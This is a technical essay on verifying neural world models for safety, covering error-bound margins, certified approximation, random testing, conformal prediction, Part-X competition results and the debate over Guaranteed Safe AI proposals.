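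We can reduce the danger by executing only the beginning of a counterexample and stopping while the robot is still safe. This is sometimes enough to refute a prediction. If the car's model has learned a deceleration of 4 m/s², it predicts that braking from 20 m/s will slow the car to 16 m/s after one second. If the measured speed is 14 m/s, the model is wrong, and the car is still 23 m from the obstacle. But a shortened run can't confirm the crash. We also learn little about a grasp if the robot stops before touching the object, and Guo and colleagues found that most prediction errors arise during contact.

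Another option is to run the test at a lower speed, with less force or with a softer object. Braking from 10 m/s takes 8.3 m at 6 m/s² and 12.5 m at 4 m/s², so a slow test can distinguish the two models. Applying the result to 20 m/s assumes that the car decelerates equally hard at both speeds. The slow test won't reveal whether the brakes overheat at the higher speed. Similarly, testing a gripper with an empty cup won't show whether it can hold a full one.

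When testers add these runs to the training data, they should therefore record the speed, force and object actually used in a scaled-down run, and mark the outcome of a shortened run as unknown. If they label the shortened run safe, the model will learn to predict success for an action that might have failed a second later.

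## What the absence of counterexamples says about the real system

Suppose the loop has ended well. The verifier finds no counterexample in the final network, and the network now reproduces every replay. It is tempting to conclude that the real system is safe, but that conclusion is the last of four separate claims:

- The network is safe, meaning that no allowed start state and inputs lead it to a bad state.
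- The network matches the replayed runs.
- The network is accurate throughout a region of states and inputs, including those nobody has tried.
- The target system is safe.

A loop that ends this way supports only the first two. The braking car's network satisfied both after the dry-track replay, but the real car still crashed in the rain. An engineer can infer that the car is safe from the network's safety only if the network is accurate throughout the region and the safety margin is large enough to cover any remaining error.

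### How large the margin must be

Suppose the network and the real system start in the same state and receive the same inputs, and the network's one-step prediction is never off by more than *e*. Let *L* be the network's Lipschitz constant, so that its predictions from two states a distance *d* apart differ by at most *Ld*.

After *k* steps, the predicted and real states are some distance *d*ₖ apart. In the next step, the network starts from a slightly wrong state, which can turn *d*ₖ into as much as *L*·*d*ₖ. Its prediction could also have been off by *e* from the right state. So

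*d*ₖ₊₁ ≤ *L*·*d*ₖ + *e*

The distance is zero at the start, at most *e* after one step, and at most *e*(1 + *L*) after two. After *T* steps it is at most

*e*(1 + *L* + … + *L*^(*T*−1)) = *e*(*L*^*T* − 1)/(*L* − 1)

or simply *eT* if *L* is 1. With *e* = 0.01, *L* = 1.1 and *T* = 20, this comes to about 0.57. If every path of the network has a robustness above 0.57, every path of the target system has a robustness above zero. (This assumes that moving a path by some distance changes its robustness by no more than that distance. Margins such as the distance to an obstacle behave this way, and so do minimums and maximums of them.)

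The required margin depends heavily on *L*. For *e* = 0.01:

| *L* | Margin for 20 steps | Margin for 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.57 | 11.6 |
| 1.5 | 66 | 13 million |

*Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) notes that values above 1 are normal for chaotic systems and for robots that handle objects. It proposes networks that predict the state many steps ahead directly, so that errors don't feed into later predictions. But one would then have to bound the error over whole sequences of inputs, and a 20-step prediction with one input per step depends on 20 inputs.

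The bound has two versions. *ATLAS* (2026) uses the network's Lipschitz constant, as above, and measures *e* in states that the real system visits. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the real system's constant and measures *e* in states that the network predicts. The first suits testers better because they can calculate a limit on *L* from the network's weights and use their recordings to find the network's errors in real states.

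For systems that vary from run to run, *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) bounds the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and real distributions of states. This is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If this distance is at most 0.01 at some step, and every state the network predicts for that step is at least 0.5 from any bad state, the probability that the real system is in a bad state at that step is at most 0.01/0.5, or 2%.

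A verifier can avoid the formula by including the error in the model. *Neural Abstractions* adds a disturbance of size up to *e* to the network's output and lets the disturbance change at every moment. The actual prediction error is one of the allowed disturbances, so every path of the real system is also a path of the disturbed network, and the real system is safe if the disturbed network is safe.

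This method needs no Lipschitz constant, but a network whose output varies continuously still can't reproduce a jump like the one at the cart's wall. Its worst-case error near the wall is at least half the jump's height.

### Certifying the error

Both methods need an upper limit on the error, and replays can't supply one. The largest error seen in the replays is only a lower limit on *e*, because the network may be less accurate elsewhere.

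Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, give an example of how much ordinary testing can miss. They trained a network to predict 50 future states of a simple system whose equations they knew. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, or a typical error of about 0.045. Their verifier certified that the error stays within 0.1 over 99.03% of the region, but found 29 points where it exceeds 0.1.

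The verifier uses CEGAR again, this time with accuracy as the requirement. It divides the region into boxes and, in each box, replaces the real equations with a linear function plus an interval guaranteed to contain the remainder. It then looks for a point where the network could differ from this enclosure by more than *e*. If there is none, it certifies the box. If there is one, it evaluates the real equations at that point to check whether the network's error actually exceeds *e*. If the error doesn't, the enclosure is too loose, and the verifier splits the box in two.

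*Neural Abstractions* combines such a check with training. When the solver finds a point where the error is too large, the method adds that point and nearby ones to the training data, retrains the network and checks the whole region again. This resembles the replay loop, but here a counterexample is any inaccurate prediction, whether or not it involves a failure. The method therefore corrects missed failures as well as false alarms. When no counterexample is left, the method has proved the bound *e*.

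Certification requires knowing the equations, or at least linear functions guaranteed to lie above and below them in every box. Mathiesen and colleagues stress that such functions are enough, but recorded runs alone can't guarantee that the bounds hold. Size is also a problem. The largest system they certified had seven variables. Certifying it took 95 seconds, while an older solver ran out of time after an hour. Ross and Bagnell's helicopter had 21 state variables, and a camera image has thousands.

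In one test that used no equations, a network with 4.2 million weights was trained on runs of a chaotic system, and a network with 67,000 weights was trained to imitate it. Checking that the small network stays within 0.6 of the large one took 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes. An engineer could use this kind of check to search a small network for counterexamples and carry the result over to a large world model, but the check would not bound how far either network is from the real system.

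A partial certificate is still useful. Mathiesen and colleagues suggest keeping the system out of the uncertified boxes. A verifier can do this by treating those boxes as bad states.

### Smoothness and dense sampling

A tester without equations for the target system can assume that it is smooth and sample it densely. Suppose the network and the target system both have Lipschitz constants of at most *L* = 1.1, and the measured error is at most 0.005 at every tested point. As in the cart example, the error can then grow by at most 2*L* = 2.2 per unit of distance from a tested point. To keep the error below 0.01 throughout the region, the tester needs a tested point within about 0.0023 of every point in it.

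If each variable ranges from 0 to 1 and the tester uses a regular grid, this takes 220 values per variable. Two variables need 48,400 points, and three, such as a car's speed, distance from the obstacle and brake pressure, need 10.6 million. The helicopter's 21 state variables and four controls need more than 10⁵⁸. The tester runs the target system for only one step from each point, but has to be able to start the system there.

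The target system's *L* is also a guess, because the steepest change in the data gives only a lower limit on it. The data doesn't show a jump that no sample reached, as with the cart's missing wall.

### Fresh random runs

Statistical tests don't require the system's equations or assume that it is smooth, but they only put an upper bound on how often it fails. The tester draws start states and inputs at random from a fixed distribution, such as a record of ordinary driving, and runs the real system on them. If 300 independent runs contain no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate for that distribution is below 1%, because a system that fails in 1% of runs would complete 300 without a failure less than 5% of the time.

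In general, *N* runs without a failure put an upper limit of about 3/*N* on the failure rate, so showing that a system fails less than once in a million runs takes about three million failure-free runs. Even 300 runs would take 17.5 days with LuxSpace's satellite model, or 12 days on the track in Concord at 25 runs a day.

The guarantee covers future runs drawn in the same way. It no longer holds if the weather changes or a new planner chooses different actions. It also doesn't protect against someone who searches for the rare inputs that cause a failure.

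The tester can combine these fresh runs with the network by recording, for each run, the largest distance between the predicted and real paths. If that distance stays below 0.57 in all 300 runs, then with 95% confidence it reaches 0.57 in fewer than 1% of runs. Any requirement that the network satisfies with a margin of 0.57 then holds in at least 99% of runs of the real system. This includes requirements written later, with no further runs. Because the tester measures whole paths, they don't need to know *e* or *L*.

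Conformal prediction is similar but calculates the margin from data. Suppose the tester makes 99 fresh runs and ranks them by the largest distance between each run's predicted and real paths. The next run drawn in the same way is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in this ranking. Its distance therefore has at least a 95% probability of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded distance. If the verifier proves that the network is safe with this distance as the margin, the next run is safe with a probability of at least 95%.

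The only assumption is that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. But the 95% is an average over all situations. If 4% of driving takes place in the rain, the network could be wrong on every run in the rain and still be right on 95% of runs overall.

### Why the replays do not count as a test

Hundreds of replayed counterexamples without a confirmed failure can't replace fresh runs. Suppose 5% of runs end in a crash, and every crash happens on a wet road where the network wrongly predicts a safe stop. The loop replays only predicted crashes, so 300 replays will include none of the real ones. Applying the statistical formula to those replays would give a failure rate below 1%. With 300 random runs, the chance of missing every crash is about one in five million.

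The replays can't show how accurate the final network is either, because the loop trained the network on them.

Testing on fresh runs can also mislead if it is repeated. Suppose a tester tries each new network on 300 fresh runs, retrains it if any prediction is too far off, and stops at the first clean result. A network that is too far off in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing. If the loop produces ten such networks, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. To keep that chance at 5%, the tester would need 528 runs in each of the ten rounds. The tester would need only 300 random runs if they were kept out of the loop and used once, on the final network.

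### Part-X

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, point out that clever sampling makes falsification tools fast but also makes it hard to draw conclusions when they find no counterexamples. Their algorithm, Part-X, tries to search quickly and still give a guarantee when it finds none.

Part-X describes each test by a list of numbers, such as the start state and the inputs, and divides the space of possible tests into boxes. In each box, it fits a Gaussian process to the measured robustness, a statistical model that predicts the robustness of untried tests and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Part-X classifies a box as satisfying the requirement if even a pessimistic estimate of robustness is positive throughout the box, and as violating it if even an optimistic estimate is negative throughout. Otherwise it splits the box and runs more tests, favouring those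 with low predicted robustness. It uses the results to estimate the share of the whole space that fails.

The tests don't have to be random, because the Gaussian process takes their positions into account. Part-X can even analyse tests chosen by another tool, so a tester could give it the replays from a loop. However, Pedrielli and colleagues assume that the space can be divided into pieces within which robustness is smooth, that the Gaussian process's settings are known, and that the first tests produce a model that passes cross-validation. They also describe an earlier method that uses conformal regression to decide which boxes to keep, discard or split. It gives a probabilistic guarantee for each box, but the user has to decide how to distribute the samples, and that choice can affect the results.

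In ARCH-COMP 2026, Part-X was the only tool to report such guarantees, with results carried over from 2025. Khandait and colleagues give its 95% confidence intervals but do not analyse them in depth. The competition's random tests provide a check on these intervals, because the share of random runs that fail estimates the same quantity. The table covers trials with a prescribed input shape, and the comparison assumes that both methods drew from the same range of inputs.

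| Requirement | Part-X's interval for the failing share | Share of random runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 0 to 7.7% | 2.1% |
| Pacemaker keeps its pulse count within limits | 0 to 0.34% | 0.06% |
| AT6b (speed stays below 50 if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm) | 3.4% to 19.7% | 0.2% |
| Car stays in second gear for 2.5 s after shifting into it | 0 to 0 | 1.3% |
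| Five cars keep their gaps above 7.5 | 0 to 0 | 0.07% |
| Last two cars regularly keep a gap of at least 8 for 5 s | 0 to 0 | None in 15,000 |

The first two intervals contain the random estimate, but the lower end of the AT6b interval is about 16 times that estimate. For second gear and for the five gaps, Part-X estimated the failing share of the space as zero, although it had found violations in all ten trials of each. This is possibly because the published algorithm calculates the failing share from boxes it has classified as violating, so a failure in an unclassified box may not count.

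For the requirement in the last row, neither Part-X nor random testing found a failure. CRLFal, a tool based on reinforcement learning, found a failure in eight of ten trials, after only 44 simulations on average. An estimate that failures take up none of the space may therefore be almost right even though the system is unsafe.

A 95% interval has its stated coverage only if its assumptions hold. Gear shifts cause jumps, and the robustness of AT6b often does not depend on the car's speed at all, so a smooth model may fit these requirements badly.

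### After retraining

A safety proof or certified error bound applies to one particular set of weights, so it is no longer valid once retraining changes them. *Neural Abstractions* therefore checks the whole region again after every round of training.

A failure rate measured on the target system stays valid, because it doesn't depend on the network. The runs that the tester kept out of the loop also remain useful. The tester can check the new network against them by simulating it on the recorded inputs, without running the target system again, as long as nobody has used the recordings to train the network or to choose between versions of it.

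It may also be possible to update the certified bound without certifying the new network from scratch. If a verifier shows that the new network is within δ of the old one everywhere in the region, the new network's error is at most *e* + δ. The compression test by Mathiesen and colleagues shows that this comparison is possible, though slow. However, δ must be at least as large as the change that corrected the false alarm. If the old error bound was 0.01 and retraining changed some prediction by 0.05, the new bound is at least 0.06, and the margin needed for 20 steps rises from 0.57 to 3.4. After a large correction, it is better to certify the new network from scratch.

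When proofs take hours or days, it makes sense to run only quick searches inside the loop and run the full proof once the network has stopped changing. But a network that must keep learning after deployment never stops changing.

### The dispute over guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, whose authors include David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and Yoshua Bengio, proposes proofs of this kind for powerful AI systems. Supporters and critics disagree mainly about the world model's accuracy and whether anyone can bound its error in the situations where such systems would act.

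In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Florent Delgrange proposes treating verification as continual calibration between the model and its environment. When the safety margin shrinks, the verifier would reject risky changes, send the agent to collect data in critical places or refine the model. In one example, a delivery robot that has learned to use the main corridor of a warehouse finds a shortcut it has rarely visited. The robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there, so its model predicts no danger. The verifier should mark the shortcut as uncertified until there is enough data.

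This would keep the robot from trusting its model just because the model predicts no collision. It works for the shortcut because the robot can tell that it has rarely been there. It would not work for the car in the rain if the car's state contains only speed and distance, because the wet road would look familiar.

Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of a model's error are conservative and often assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored environment. Those assumptions fail when an agent keeps changing its behaviour. One of Delgrange's suggestions is to keep a set of models that all fit the data and accept a new policy only if it is an improvement in all of them. So far, this works mainly for small systems with data collected in advance.

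Critics doubt that calibration can make a model accurate enough. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that proofs about biological harm would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. We don't yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does, and an exact model would also have to include quantum chemistry.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by a supporter of the proposal, replies to this talk and other criticism. In the comments, one critic asks how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, meaning a model that includes everything people might do. Another comment calls it "risible" to claim that such models can be both sound and informative.

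The braking car shows what the critics mean. A model that allows any deceleration from 4 to 6 m/s² covers both the dry and the wet road, and is still enough to prove that the car can stop within 40 m from up to 17.9 m/s. A model that allows 0 to 10 m/s² covers almost every road but can't be used to prove anything useful, because it includes a car with no brakes. Engineers can measure a range for brakes that is wide enough to be safe and narrow enough to be useful, but nobody has shown how to find such a range for human psychology.

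Agustin Martinez Suñe answers another objection, that the approach promises a failure rate of zero, by pointing out that a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. This is a fair correction, but the probability still comes from the model. Suppose the model gives a 0.1% chance of harm over 20 steps, and at each step its probability for any event may be off by 0.1 percentage points. The real chance of harm could then be as high as 2.1%. To rule this out, someone has to know how accurate the model is.

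The two sides agree most about software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write formally verified programs, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. Someone replying to the "risible" comment accepts that most of the proposal is at an early stage but sees real promise in securing software. A program is already a formal description of what it will do, so the gap between a proof about its code and the real system is mostly in the compiler and the hardware. That gap is much wider for a robot in a warehouse, and wider still for a person reading an AI system's advice.

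The commenter who wrote "risible" also approves of monitoring AI systems while they run, but thinks it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That doesn't follow if the guarantee depends on an error bound. A monitor can compare each prediction with what happens next and raise an alarm when the error exceeds *e*, because the proof then no longer applies.

But the alarm may come too late. When the car brakes from 20 m/s on a wet road, it loses only 0.4 m/s in the first tenth of a second, not the 0.6 m/s the network predicted. A monitor could detect this at once, 38 m before the obstacle, but at 4 m/s² the car needs another 48 m to stop. To avoid the crash, it would have had to test its brakes earlier in the drive.
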